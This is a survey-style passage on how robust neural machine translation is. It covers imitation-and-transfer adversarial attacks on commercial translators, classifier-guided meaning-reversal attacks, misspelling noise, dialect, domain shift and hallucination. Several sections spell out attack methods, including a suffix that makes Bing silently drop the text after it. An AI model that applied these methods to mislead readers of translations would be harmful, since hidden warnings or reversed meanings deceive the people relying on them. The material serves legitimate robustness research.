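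### Attacks built on a copy

Wallace, Stern and Song (2020), in *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, cited the "good morning" and Hong Kong errors as reasons to carry out such a search. They wanted to attack the English-German services of Google, Bing and Systran but couldn't see the services' gradients, so they trained a copy of each service and attacked the copy.

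To copy a translation service, Wallace and colleagues sent it about 4.5 million English sentences and trained a Transformer on the German that came back. The copies came within 0.6 BLEU of the originals on a standard news test and within 0.9 on transcripts of talks. The researchers estimated that the training data for one copy could cost as little as $10.

An attacker also needs the copy to make the same mistakes as the original. Wallace and colleagues compared the outputs of models they had trained themselves. A copy's translations scored 69.7 BLEU against its original's, while two models trained on the same data from different random starting points scored 62.1 against each other.

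They then attacked the copies using HotFlip's gradient ranking. At each position, they ran the 50 top-ranked token swaps through the model and kept the best. They looked for four kinds of failure.

The first was a specific wrong word. In one example, a person calls for help because the temperature is over 100°F, and Google's translation keeps the figure. When the English was changed to "102°F", which is about 39°C, Google wrote "22°C", a pleasant room temperature. Another example used a sentence about feeling grey because Hong Kong had decided to join China. After a small edit to the sentence, Systran wrote the German for "happy".

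Wallace and colleagues chose those sentences by hand. To test the attack quantitatively, they took 200 news sentences, picked a German word with a listed opposite in each translation, and tried to make the opposite appear. They did not let the attack insert the opposite or any of its listed synonyms into the English.

For the second kind of failure, they started from a threatening sentence, such as "I will bomb the country", and replaced its tokens one at a time as long as the translation stayed the same. The result was English gibberish that still produced a fluent threat in German. They tested this attack on the same 200 news sentences and counted how often they could garble the source without changing its translation.

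| Service | BLEU of service and copy | Opposite word: success on copy | Share that transferred | Nonsense: success on copy | Share that transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 32.0 and 31.5 | 87.5% | 22.0% | 88.0% | 17.5% |
| Bing | 32.9 and 32.4 | 79.5% | 12.0% | 90.5% | 14.5% |
| Systran | 27.8 and 27.6 | 77.0% | 23.0% | 91.0% | 11.0% |

The transfer rates count only attacks that had worked on the copy. Multiplying them by the success rates on the copy gives the share of all sentences for which the attacker got the opposite word from the real service, about 19% with Google, 10% with Bing and 18% with Systran. Some of these translations may be correct, because the attacks changed about one token in ten, which is enough to reverse a sentence's meaning, and apart from the ban on synonyms nothing required the edited English to keep its meaning.

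Copying the target system helped attacks transfer to it. Attacks built on an ordinary translator trained on public data transferred to Google 8.8% of the time, about half as often as attacks built on the copy of Google.

The other two attacks used a phrase that an attacker could add to any sentence. Wallace and colleagues found such phrases by averaging the gradient over many inputs. Adding one of them to the end of a sentence made Systran's translation almost unrelated to the original translation, with a BLEU score of 5.46 between the two. Adding seven random tokens in the same place left scores of about 60, so the damage didn't come merely from adding extra tokens.

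The last phrase made Bing leave out the phrase itself and everything after it in 76 of 100 test sentences. One of them gave a politician's date of birth and then, after the phrase, a secret code. The German translation stopped after the date of birth but read as if it were complete. A warning at the end of a text could be lost in the same way.

All these attacks date from April 2020, and Wallace and colleagues reported them to the three companies. The results are weak evidence of how often the same attacks would work on today's services.

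Wallace and colleagues also designed a defence that makes a translation service harder to copy. For each sentence, the service generates 100 alternative translations and discards those that differ too much from its first choice. Training a copy on a translation moves the copy's parameters in some direction. From the remaining alternatives, the service returns the one whose direction differs most from the first choice's. The service has no access to the attacker's model, so it estimates the directions with ten versions of a model of its own.

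They tested this on German-English models they had trained themselves. At one setting, the copy's BLEU score fell from 34.5 to 32.7 and the original's from 34.6 to 33.8. At the most aggressive setting, the share of nonsense attacks that transferred from the copy to the original fell from 38% to 27%. A defence of this kind is unlikely to bring that share to zero, because 11.5% of attacks transferred even between two models trained on separate halves of the data. Honest users would get slightly worse translations, and the provider would need more computing power to generate and process 100 candidates per sentence.

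### Pushing a translation into another class

Swapping one word for its opposite doesn't always reverse a sentence's meaning, and there are many other ways to reverse it. *A Classification-Guided Approach for Adversarial Attacks against Neural Machine Translation* (Sadrizadeh, Dolamic and Frossard, 2023) therefore uses a classifier to check whether the overall meaning has changed. Its attack, ACT (Altering Class of Translation), edits a source sentence until the classifier puts the translation in a different class, such as positive instead of negative. The attack is black-box, though it uses the classifier's scores as well as its labels.

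ACT adapts TextFooler and another attack on classifiers, BAE, which takes its replacement words from a language model. ACT stops when the edited sentence meets two conditions:

sim(y, y′) < 0.4

max over i ≠ z of w′ᵢ − w′_z > 2

In the first condition, y and y′ are the translations before and after the edit, and sim is the BLEU score between them on a scale from 0 to 1. In the second, z is the original class and w′ᵢ is the classifier's score for class i on the new translation, before it converts scores to probabilities. If a translation scores 1.0 for negative and 2.4 for positive, the label has changed but the gap is only 1.4, so the search continues. Scores of 1.0 and 3.5 give a gap of 2.5, which is enough.

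ACT decides which words to replace first by deleting each word in turn and computing w′_z + 3 · sim(y, y′). A low value means the word matters to both the class and the wording of the translation.

Sadrizadeh and colleagues attacked Marian translators with film reviews and news items. They counted a success only if a second classifier, which the attack had never used, also put the translation in a new class:

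| Attack | Film reviews, French | Film reviews, German | News topics, French |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT with TextFooler | 40.2% | 40.8% | 22.8% |
| ACT with BAE | 38.1% | 31.6% | 7.6% |
| TransFool | 10.2% | 12.4% | 3.3% |
| Nearest-word swaps | 9.0% | 12.1% | 2.0% |
| Seq2Sick | 2.1% | 2.7% | not reported |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older attacks, which were not designed to change the class, but it shows that an attack can greatly lower a translation's BLEU score without changing its overall meaning. The edited reviews also worked against two other translators, with lower success rates of 25% and 32%.

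In some published examples, the translation completely reverses the meaning. One review calls a film a "startlingly unfunny comedy" that never examines its idea that bombing buildings is the funniest thing in the world. After ACT changed "thing" to "one", the French translation from the multilingual model mBART50 described a surprisingly fun comedy that explores the idea thoroughly. In another review, ACT replaced "irritating" with "distasteful", and the German translation called the cartoon one of the most tasteful.

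### Whether the translator or the judge failed

A changed label doesn't prove that the translation is wrong, because the attack may have fooled the classifier instead. Sadrizadeh and colleagues illustrate this with a review that calls a film "unflinchingly bleak and desperate". ACT replaced "desperate" with "upsetting", and the translator wrote French for "light and moving, endless". The translation was wrong, and the classifier correctly labelled it positive. Plain TextFooler also replaced "bleak" with "melancholy". This time the French was accurate and gloomy, but the classifier again labelled it positive.

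Both of ACT's conditions are meant to exclude cases like the second. When Sadrizadeh and colleagues required only a changed label, 28% of the film reviews also changed class according to the second classifier. The old and new French translations had a BLEU similarity of 58 out of 100. With both conditions, the success rate rose to 40% and the similarity fell to 30. A low similarity doesn't prove that the new translation is wrong, because correctly translated edits also lower it, as with "Oregon" and "Quebec".

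The edits may also have changed the class of the source text. An English classifier gave only 72% of the edited reviews their original label. In one published example, ACT changed "it's nothing we haven't seen before" to "it's material we haven't seen before", which means the opposite. When Sadrizadeh and colleagues required the English label to stay the same, the attack's success rate fell from 40.2% to 33.9%. The lower figure is fairer, although it relies on another classifier that an edit could fool.

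As a more direct test, three volunteers with good French read each of 80 successful translations and labelled it positive or negative. Sadrizadeh and colleagues report that the majority label agreed with the "ground-truth labels (in the dataset)" in 71.3% of cases, or 57 of 80. Those labels describe the original reviews, so on a literal reading the volunteers saw a changed sentiment in only 23 translations. But the researchers take the figure to mean that the volunteers mostly agreed with the classifier, which would make it 57. Given the overall success rate of 40%, ACT would have reversed the sentiment of about 12% of all reviews on the first reading, or about 29% on the second.

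Raina and Gales (2023), in *Sentiment Perception Adversarial Attacks on Neural Machine Translation Systems*, ran a clearer human test of a similar attack. They wanted to change how positive or negative a translation sounds to a reader, even if its content stays much the same. In their example, "I won the competition" becomes "I hardly won the competition".

Raina and Gales's attack deletes each source word in turn to see how much the translation's sentiment changes, then replaces the most influential words with dictionary synonyms. It may change only a set fraction of the words. The edited source must keep its sentiment label, and its perplexity must stay below 1.5 times the test set average. They tested the attack on news sentences with strong translation models from a 2019 competition. The share of German-English translations that a classifier labelled with the target sentiment, positive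 or negative, rose by more than 30%. For Russian-English translations, it rose by less than 20%.

In one German example, a footballer "unluckily" scores an own goal. The attack replaced the German for "unluckily" with a rarer word, which the translator left out while keeping the rest of the match report intact. The classifier's estimated probability that the English was positive rose from 8% to 61%. In a Russian example, the original sentence is about a treaty that should open Skopje's path to NATO and the EU. The attack added words meaning "for the good of", and in the English translation Skopje would "benefit NATO and the EU". This translation was largely accurate, but the attack had made the source itself more positive.

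Human annotators found few such changes of sentiment in the source. They compared 50 pairs of original and edited sentences for each translation direction and saw a change in none of the English sources, 2% of the Russian ones and 4% of the German ones. Their accuracy at telling edited sentences from authentic ones was close to chance, between 49% and 54%. This is surprising for German, because the edited football report pairs a noun with the wrong article. However, the annotators also had English versions of the German and Russian sentences from Google Translate, which would hide such a mistake.

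To check whether the attack had fooled the classifier, Raina and Gales asked people to label 100 translations from each model, half of which the classifier had called positive and half negative. For unaltered sources, people agreed with the classifier on 93% of translations from German and 92% from Russian. For attacked sources, agreement fell to 89% and 87%, so the classifier was still a good guide to what readers perceived.

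However, the sample included attacked translations whose label had not changed, and the classifier would be more likely to mislabel those whose label had. If a third of the German sample had changed label, and all the extra disagreement was about that third, people would still have agreed with the classifier on about 81% of it. So most of the changes in sentiment were probably real, though a real change can be as slight as the loss of the word "unluckily".

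Raina and Gales also attacked the classifier directly, by swapping synonyms in the finished English translation. For Russian, this worked better than attacking the source text. For German, it worked less well than attacking the source when the attack replaced no more than 40% of the words. A synonym can make an English sentence only slightly more positive, whereas an edit to the source can cause a mistranslation that adds a strongly positive word or drops a negative one.

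## Spelling errors and social-media text in translation

Ordinary misspellings could once ruin a machine translation, as Belinkov and Bisk (2017) showed in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*. They misspelled words in French, German and Czech transcripts of TED talks, without searching for the most harmful errors, and ran the transcripts through systems that translated them into English.

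Their natural errors came from Wikipedia's edit history and from essays by language learners. They replaced every word that had a recorded error with that error, about 40% of words in French and German and 51% in Czech. They also made artificial errors by swapping two neighbouring letters in every word of four or more letters, scrambling whole words, or replacing one letter per word with its neighbour on the keyboard.

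Nematus, a leading system of the time, scored 34.2 BLEU on the clean German text, 10.7 with natural errors, 3.4 with letter swaps and 0.6 with keyboard typos. Google Translate's score fell from 38.7 to 18.6 with natural errors. These error rates are high, since few people misspell 40% of their words. Still, a German speaker had no trouble translating a scrambled paragraph that Nematus mostly copied untranslated.

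### How a typo reaches the translation

A common word is usually a single token, and the model has learned its vector from thousands of examples. The misspelled form is not in the vocabulary, so the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, splits it into shorter pieces. For instance, "noise" might be one token while "nosie" becomes "nos" and "ie", whose vectors are unrelated to the meaning of "noise". In *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, Peters and Martins (2024) found that keyboard typos raised the average number of tokens per English word from 1.25 to 2.71 for one small translation model.

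Broken tokens can't be the whole explanation, because letter swaps also hurt a model that read single letters. In Belinkov and Bisk's tests, swaps cut its German score from 30.0 to 5.7. The model had learned to recognise familiar runs of letters, which swaps also break up. Belinkov and Bisk then built a model that ignores letter order by averaging the vectors of all the letters in a word. It scored 34.3 on French whether or not the words were scrambled, but a similar model that kept the order scored 42.5 on clean text. Keyboard typos, which introduce a new letter, still reduced the averaging model's score to 4.3.

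### Training on misspelled text

When Belinkov and Bisk trained models on one kind of error, the models learned to handle that kind but little else. After training on keyboard typos, their French model scored 38.9 on typos, compared with 8.3 for the ordinary model. It scored only 10.6 on letter swaps and 16.9 on natural errors, the latter slightly worse than the ordinary model's 17.4. Training on natural errors raised the score on natural errors to 36.0 but lowered the score on clean text from 42.5 to 28.8. Training on a mixture of scrambling, typos and natural errors gave scores between 31.8 and 37.0 on every test but lowered the score on clean text by more than five points.

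Even the success with natural errors is limited, because the training and test errors came from the same lists. Belinkov and Bisk examined about 40 of the natural German errors to see why artificial ones had prepared the models so badly. About a third spelled the word as it sounds, such as "Trozdem" for "Trotzdem", and another third left out letters. Their artificial errors included neither kind.

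*Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019) reports better results from training on a mixture of four types of artificial error, including inserted letters. This training recovered between 20% (Czech) and 50% (German) of the BLEU lost to natural misspellings, but it had no clear effect on MTNT, a set of Reddit posts with professional translations.

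### How much newer models lose

Peters and Martins tested whether translation systems still needed such training by corrupting between 10% and 100% of the words in a standard test set and measuring the fall in COMET. OPUS, the weakest system they tested, is a family of small models, each trained on one language pair. They compared it with NLLB (3.3 billion parameters, 202 languages), Tower (a 7-billion-parameter language model adapted for translation) and GPT-3.5.

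For each system and each kind of error they fitted a straight line:

COMET(p) ≈ COMET(0) + m · p

Here p is the share of corrupted words, and the slope m is the change in COMET if every word contains an error. A slope of −71 means that the system loses about 7 points when a tenth of the words are misspelled. From English into French, the slopes were:

| Error in each corrupted word | OPUS | NLLB | Tower | GPT-3.5 |
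|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two letters swapped | −71.0 | −21.8 | −18.7 | −4.5 |
| One letter missing | −64.3 | −21.6 | −18.6 | −7.3 |
| One letter doubled | −47.4 | −3.6 | −2.9 | −1.3 |
| One letter replaced by its keyboard neighbour | −73.4 | −25.1 | −27.1 | −8.2 |

The four systems scored between 87.7 and 88.8 on clean text, so an ordinary test would not have shown these differences. GPT-3.5 was much weaker on misspelled Korean, with a slope of −20.9 for letter swaps.

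The larger models' scores fall more slowly as spelling errors increase, which may make these models look somewhat better than they are. When Peters and Martins corrupted French sources, NLLB and GPT-3.5 kept producing fluent English even as the errors increased. Automatic metrics can score fluent mistranslations too highly, and a reader gets no warning that the translation is wrong.

None of the open models had special training against typos, and neither size nor multilingual training is enough to explain why they improved. Peters and Martins tested these two explanations because OPUS was by far the smallest system and the only one limited to single language pairs. They used M2M-1.2B, a multilingual model about the same size as a smaller version of NLLB. M2M's translations degraded nearly as much as those of OPUS, while the smaller NLLB followed much the same curve as the full-sized one.

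The tokenizer alone doesn't determine how well a model handles typos either. Tower splits Korean words into more than six tokens on average, so a typo leaves more of the sequence intact. After letter swaps, the overlap between its noisy and clean token sequences was 50 out of 100, compared with 28 for NLLB. Yet NLLB lost less quality when translating those Korean sentences, with a slope of −22.9 compared with −26.2 for Tower.

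Newer models may have read more typos in training. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, found some support for this. They wrote a program that imitates human typing mistakes, using each language's keyboard layout, and compared its typos with random letter changes. With typos in 70% of the words, a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters scored 29.7 on translation with the realistic typos and 24.2 with the random ones. At 10% there was no difference. However, real edits from Wikipedia did more damage than either, with a score of 22.5. Some of those edits replace a word with one of a different meaning, which would hurt any translator, so the explanation remains plausible but unproved.

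Zhao and colleagues tested 18 open language models on five tasks and found that typos lowered performance, though usually less in larger models. With typos in 10% of words, the smallest Gemma model lost 9.9% of its average score and the largest, with 12 billion parameters, lost 3.7%. Typos harmed translation from English less than translation into English. They were always in the source text, so the models evidently handle misspelled English better than misspelled Armenian or Georgian.

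### Posts from Reddit and Twitter

Misspellings account for only a small part of the drop in translation quality on social-media text. About 2.2% of the English words in MTNT are misspelled. If all these misspellings were letter swaps, the slopes would predict a loss of 1.5 COMET points for OPUS and 0.1 for GPT-3.5. From English into French, OPUS scored 77.5 on MTNT's Reddit posts, ten points below its score on the standard test, and GPT-3.5 scored 81.3, 7.5 points below. The two tests use different texts, so the gap also includes the effects of slang, unfamiliar subjects and differences in how the human translators worked. Further training on such posts raised OPUS to 79.4 and NLLB from 79.2 to 80.9.

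To isolate the effect of spelling, Peters and Martins used tweets that people had rewritten in standard form. They translated both versions of each tweet and scored both translations against the standard version with COMETKiwi, a relative of COMET that needs no reference translation. In English-to-German translation, the original tweets scored lower than the standard versions by 6.5 points for OPUS, 2.7 for NLLB, 1.7 for Tower and about 1.2 for GPT-3.5.

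People had changed 6.9% of the words in the English tweets. At that rate, the letter-swap slopes predict losses of about 5.1 points for OPUS and 0.3 for GPT-3.5. The two scores have different scales, but GPT-3.5 seems to have lost several times more than random swaps would suggest. Abbreviations and slang are probably harder to decode than a word that still has all its letters, with some swapped. The scoring method may also account for some of the loss. *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard* (Nishimwe, Sagot and Bawden, 2025) found that COMETKiwi struggles with very informal output, so it may penalise a translator for keeping the style of a tweet.

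### Correcting the source first

A spelling corrector can clean text before translation, which is attractive because it can be used even with a commercial translation service. Belinkov and Bisk tried this with Google's spell-checkers, always accepting the first suggestion. For German, the BLEU score rose from 18.6 to 25.0, still far below the 38.7 for clean text. For Czech, it fell from 12.3 to 11.2. The checker often offered a long list of possible word forms, and the first was presumably often wrong.

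Peters and Martins compared JamSpell, a fast checker that processes only three words at a time, with a corrector based on mT5, a language model with 1.2 billion parameters. When at least half the words had artificial errors, the mT5 corrector raised OPUS's English-French score by more than 40 COMET points. It helped NLLB and Tower less, and correction slightly harmed GPT-3.5, which could already recognise most of the misspelled words. Running the mT5 corrector on clean text lowered COMET scores by at most 0.11 points.

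On the Reddit posts, both correctors lowered all four translators' scores by one to two points. With Tower, the mT5 corrector improved the translation of 29.2% of sentences and worsened 34.5%, while JamSpell improved 9.4% and worsened 23.8%. The posts contain few misspellings but plenty of slang and names that a corrector can mistake for misspellings, and after a wrong correction the translator no longer receives the original word. Always choosing the best of the three translations (uncorrected, JamSpell or mT5) would raise Tower's score from 80.7 to 81.6, but it is hard to know which sentences to correct.

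Correction works better when it is limited to the kinds of error the corrector is designed to fix. In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave six open language models French multiple-choice questions with missing apostrophes, missing accents or keyboard typos. Their corrector could repair only those three kinds of error. At the higher of two error rates, it raised every model's accuracy, by 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points.

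### Random typos and chosen typos

The slopes describe the effect of random typos, whereas an attacker chooses the typos that do the most damage. These experiments estimate the average damage to a translation over all allowed sets of typos, and a small average puts almost no limit on the damage from the worst set.

If each word in a 20-word sentence has five different letters, swapping one pair of neighbouring letters in each of three words can produce 72,960 versions of the sentence (1,140 choices of words times 64 choices of swaps). If one version in 10,000 reversed the meaning of the translation, a careless typist would almost never produce one, but an attacker would have about seven to choose from. Such versions are easier to find with a gradient, which Michel and colleagues used to pick their letter swaps.

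The same goes for averages over sentences. GPT-3.5's slope implies a loss of about 0.45 COMET points when a tenth of the words have swapped letters. That average could come from 1.5% of sentences losing 30 points each and the rest staying the same.

Yu and colleagues found that the models' accuracy fell by only 0.6 to 1.8 percentage points at the higher error rate. The answers that changed from right to wrong were mostly ones where the model had given its top two options similar probabilities before the edit. Their tasks are closer to classification than to translation, but a translation model also ranks tokens at every step. An attacker would presumably look for a sentence in which the right word is only slightly more probable than a harmful one.

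These tests left out some of the riskiest typos. Zhao and colleagues' program does not alter numbers. Yu and colleagues excluded certain misspellings that form another word, such as "d'eux" ("of them") without its apostrophe, which becomes "deux" ("two"). Excluding these misspellings makes it easier to decide what the correct translation is, but a translation system could easily translate such a word as written, where a person would guess the intended word from context.

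### Informal style and dialect

There is no agreed way to translate informal words, unlike misspelled words, which have a correct form. Nishimwe and colleagues compared the instructions for translating four collections of posts. Translators for one collection put everything into standard language, while those for another kept the style, so that the French "ouiii" became "yesss". A translation that is right for one collection can therefore score lower on another. Giving Gemma 2, a language model with 9 billion parameters, explicit instructions about style raised its COMET score on one collection by up to nine points, mostly because it stopped leaving out the usernames at the start of tweets.

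Other failures were plain errors. In one French post, the writer begs Thomas to leave Nabila, spelling "s'il te plaît" ("please") roughly as it sounds, "stoplé". Gemma translated this as "Thomas stopped, quit Nabila", and the instructions didn't help. Gemma also softened vulgar language by default, which would matter to a moderator reading abuse in translation. Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, refused up to 3% of requests, and up to 8% when instructed to preserve profanity. These are small models from 2024, and the leading models of 2026 may well translate the same posts correctly.

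Dialect seems to be a problem for newer and larger models too. A dialect has its own words and grammar, so a model can't convert it to the standard form by correcting typos. The Arabic greeting that led to a man's arrest in 2017 was colloquial, and *Current state of LLMs for Arabic dialectal machine translation* (2026), which tested 16 language models on 16 dialects, still describes translating Arabic dialects as a challenging problem. *LLMs for Low-Resource Dialect Translation Using Context-Aware Prompting* (Prama, Danforth and Dodds, 2025) tested models including GPT-4.1, Grok 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 on Sylheti, which it treats as a dialect of Bangla. The models had difficulty translating Sylheti vocabulary, but the translations consistently improved when the prompt included grammar rules, a dictionary of 2,260 words and idioms, and a check for authenticity.

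*Evaluating Japanese Dialect Robustness Across Speech and Text-based Large Language Models* (2026) defines robustness as the translation score on dialect divided by the score on the standard language. A value near 1 means that dialect makes little difference, but both scores can still be low. A system that scores 20 on both has a ratio of 1, while one that scores 60 on the standard language and 45 on dialect has a ratio of only 0.75 but is much more useful.

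Rewriting dialect in the standard language before translating it can also help. *How Robust Are LLMs to Vietnamese Dialects?* (2026) describes a collection of more than 13,000 sentence pairs, in dialect and standard Vietnamese, from all 63 provinces, and reports that this kind of rewriting improved machine translation. The correctors that damaged Reddit posts were trained on other kinds of text, whereas this collection contains the dialect forms that need rewriting.

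## Translation outside the training domain

A translation model can fail even on a correctly spelled sentence in standard language if the subject or style is unlike its training text. Müller, Rios and Sennrich (2019), in *Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation*, trained a model on German documents about medicines and their English translations, then gave it the sentence "Aber geh subtil dabei vor" ("But be subtle about it"). The model wrote that pharmacokinetic parameters, which describe how the body processes a drug, are "not significantly affected in patients with renal impairment", and added a reference to section 5.2.

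The output is fluent and would fit in a medicine leaflet, but it is unrelated to the German sentence, which nobody had tampered with.

### Training on one subject, testing on another

Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, measured the effect of domain shift with five collections of German-English text: law, medicine, software, translations of the Koran, and film subtitles. They trained separate translators on each collection and tested every translator on all five. For each collection they built a neural encoder-decoder model and a statistical system, an older kind of translator that assembles its output from phrases in the training data. Müller and colleagues later repeated the medical part of the experiment with a Transformer. The systems trained on medical text had these BLEU scores:

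| Test text | Neural, 2017 | Statistical, 2017 | Neural, 2019 | Statistical, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 39.4 | 43.5 | 61.5 | 58.4 |
| Law | 3.9 | 10.2 | 25.3 | 19.8 |
| Software | 2.0 | 8.5 | 17.1 | 21.4 |
| Koran | 0.6 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Subtitles | 1.4 | 5.8 | 3.4 | 4.7 |

The two studies used different test sentences, so their scores are not directly comparable. Within each study, both kinds of system did far worse outside medicine. The neural model did worse than the other system on all four unfamiliar subjects in the 2017 study, but the two averages were almost equal in the 2019 study (11.7 and 11.8).

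When Müller and colleagues trained a neural model on all five subjects, it scored 62.3 on law, 44.7 on software, 18.5 on subtitles and 15.9 on the Koran. Even the scores on subtitles and the Koran were several times the medical model's, so the difficulty of the texts alone doesn't explain that model's poor results. Unknown words can't explain the pattern either. About 20% of the words in the software test never occurred in the medical training data, slightly more than for the Koran or the subtitles, yet the medical model did much better on software.

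Similar BLEU scores can also hide very different failures. Koehn and Knowles cite "Schaue um dich herum" ("Look around you"), from the subtitles. The neural model trained on software translated it as "Switches to paused", and the one trained on the Koran wrote "Take heed of your own souls". The statistical system trained on medicine produced "Schaue by dich around", which any reader can see is useless.

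Müller and colleagues measured this difference with human ratings. One of them rated 100 sentences per subject without knowing which system had translated them. The rater saw both the source and the translation when judging adequacy (whether the translation conveys the source's content), but only the translation when judging fluency. Outside medicine, 84% of the neural translations were inadequate, compared with 57% of the statistical ones. But the neural output was more fluent. On the Koran, 36% of it was fluent, compared with 2% for the statistical system.

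Müller and colleagues counted a translation as a hallucination if it was inadequate but at least partly fluent. The neural model hallucinated on 35% of sentences outside medicine and the statistical system on 4%. On medical text the rates were 2% and 1%. The rater also placed 2% of the human reference translations in this category, so the rates on medical text may be only rating error. With a single rater, the exact figures are uncertain, but rating error is unlikely to explain the gap between 35% and 4%.

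### Relying on the words already written

Müller and colleagues point out that a neural translator, unlike a statistical system, does not have to account for every source word. If the source is unlike anything in the training data, the decoder may get little useful information from it, but the words already written are still familiar and may be enough to determine the next one. For example, after "Do not", a model trained on medicine leaflets can easily continue with "drive or use machines", regardless of the German source.

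Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, traced part of the problem to exposure bias, a mismatch between how models are trained and how they are used. During training, the model predicts each token from the source and the correct preceding tokens. In use, the preceding tokens are its own and may contain mistakes. The model may therefore learn to rely on them too much, and it isn't trained to recover from errors.

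Wang and Sennrich tested a model trained on medical text with sentences on other subjects. They compared the probabilities it gave to correct translations and to random medical sentences of the same length. The random sentences were unrelated to the source, so a model that used the source properly would give them very low probabilities. This model gave the correct translations clearly higher probabilities only for the first few tokens. After that the probabilities were similar, so a translation that starts wrongly can continue wrongly with little loss of probability.

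The same finding helps explain why a more thorough search can produce worse translations. In an invented example, the first token of the correct translation has probability 0.5, and the first token of a stock sentence from a leaflet has probability 0.1. Each later token has probability 0.4 in the correct translation and 0.5 in the stock sentence. After eight more tokens, the stock sentence is more probable. Greedy decoding would have discarded it at the first step, but a wide beam can keep it until it becomes more probable than the correct translation. In Wang and Sennrich's experiments, the hallucination rate of one model rose from 27% with greedy decoding to 39% with a beam width of 50.

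They then tried minimum risk training, which lets the model learn from its own output. For each source sentence x, the model generates several translations ỹ. Training then lowers the expected error, or risk:

R = Σ P(ỹ | x) × Δ(ỹ, y)

Here y is the reference translation, Δ is one minus a sentence-level BLEU score between 0 and 1, and the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one over the generated translations. Suppose the model generates two translations, a poor one with BLEU 0.1 and probability 0.7, and a better one with BLEU 0.6 and probability 0.3. The risk is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75. If training reverses the two probabilities, the risk falls to 0.55.

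Wang and Sennrich applied this method to two models that they had first trained in the usual way. The hallucination rate on text outside medicine fell from 35% to 29% for one model and from 33% to 26% for the other. "Wir haben ihn gefunden" ("We found him") was translated as "Do not pass it" before the change and as "We have found it" afterwards. BLEU scores on medical text hardly changed, so a developer who tested only on medical text would have missed the improvement.

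Most of the hallucinations remained, so exposure bias is probably only part of the explanation, although minimum risk training may not have fully corrected it. *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation* (2020) describes a simpler way to reduce the bias, which is to replace some tokens with random ones during training so that the model also sees incorrect text.

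### Memorised sentences and mismatched pairs

Adding one common word to a familiar sentence can also cause a hallucination. Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, found that this happens mostly with sentences the model has memorised. They measured memorisation by training ten models on different random parts of a German-English collection. For each training sentence i,

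memorisation(i) = average score on i of models trained with i − average score on i of models trained without i

where the score is chrF on a scale from 0 to 1. The result is close to 0 for a sentence that the models translate equally well without having seen it, and close to 1 for one that they can translate only if it was in their training data. The most memorised sentences tended to be odd ones, such as a row of "mjam" translated as a row of "gobble".

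Raunak and colleagues then put each of 30 common words in front of a sentence and checked whether the translation changed almost completely. At least one of the words had this effect on 51 of the 100 most memorised sentences, but on only 1 of 100 random ones. The gap shrank to 8 against 4 when they defined memorisation by exact matches with the reference instead of chrF. They left open whether memorised sentences resemble text from outside the training domain, so this result doesn't yet explain the medical model's failures.

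Bad training data can produce hallucinations on unaltered input as well. Developers collect many sentence pairs from the web automatically, and some pairs don't match. Raunak and colleagues imitated this by adding about 21,000 mismatched pairs, roughly 12% of the resulting training set. In one version, each of 21 German sentences appeared 1,000 times, with a different unrelated English sentence every time. The model's translations of 16 of those 21 sentences contained repeated phrases, such as "but the world has been in the past".

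In another version, the training data paired each of 21 English sentences with 1,000 different, unrelated German ones, as might happen when a program pairs the same cookie notice with many web pages. When the model then translated 21 German sentences it had never seen, it produced an exact copy of an English sentence from its training data for eight of them. Both effects were weaker from English into German, with 10 and 2 sentences affected. BLEU scores on an ordinary test were 34.0 and 33.3 with the two kinds of bad data, compared with 33.7 for the model trained on clean data, so such a test would not have revealed the problem.

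Developers often train one model on another's translations, which can pass these errors on. When Raunak and colleagues had the second model retranslate its original training set, an automatic check flagged 688 likely hallucinations, compared with 41 in the human translations.

### Large multilingual models

All these models were trained on small collections, and most on only one subject. By contrast, in *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models*, Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues (2023) studied M2M-100, a family of encoder-decoder models trained on 7.5 billion sentence pairs from the web in 100 languages. They looked for translations that repeated phrases or depended very little on the source. They set strict thresholds to avoid false alarms, so the true hallucination rates may be somewhat higher than those they reported.

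The largest model did not hallucinate more often on medical text than on Wikipedia text. For languages with little training data, it hallucinated on about 1.0% of Wikipedia sentences and 0.6% of sentences about COVID-19. For languages with a lot of training data, it produced no hallucinations on either. Guerreiro and colleagues suggest that the web data covers so many subjects that medicine is no longer outside the training domain.

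The amount of training data for each language mattered much more. In a larger test on Wikipedia text, translating between English and 32 other languages, the three M2M models hallucinated on an average of 11% to 15% of sentences when data was scarce, and on at most 0.025% when it was plentiful. A few very bad cases raise the scarce-data average, and the rate was below 3% in half of those translation directions. More than one in eight hallucinations in Tamil contained toxic language, and exact matches for such sentences appear in web text used to build the training data.

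Scarce training data in a language can have much the same effect as an unfamiliar subject. When Koehn and Knowles trained an English-Spanish model on only about 400,000 words, it translated "A Republican strategy to counter the re-election of Obama" into fluent Spanish about a coordinating body for the announcement of self-determination. A model trained on about 6 million words produced respectable translations.

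Small edits to the source rarely made the large models hallucinate. Guerreiro and colleagues added misspellings, capitalisation errors or an extra common word to sentences that the models translated relatively well, and the average hallucination rate stayed below 0.3% for every model. ChatGPT failed in different ways from the dedicated translation models. It sometimes answered in the wrong language, added text, or replied that it could not translate the sentence. Asking again usually produced a proper translation.

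### Language models as translators

Language models have reduced the effect of domain shift but not removed it. *Salute the Classic* (2024) repeated Koehn and Knowles's experimental design with a language model further trained on one subject at a time. The model translated unfamiliar subjects better than encoder-decoder models did, but still much worse than the subject it was trained on. Some of its mistakes were mild, such as writing "Prediction method" where the reference had "Method to calculate forecast", but others were hallucinations.

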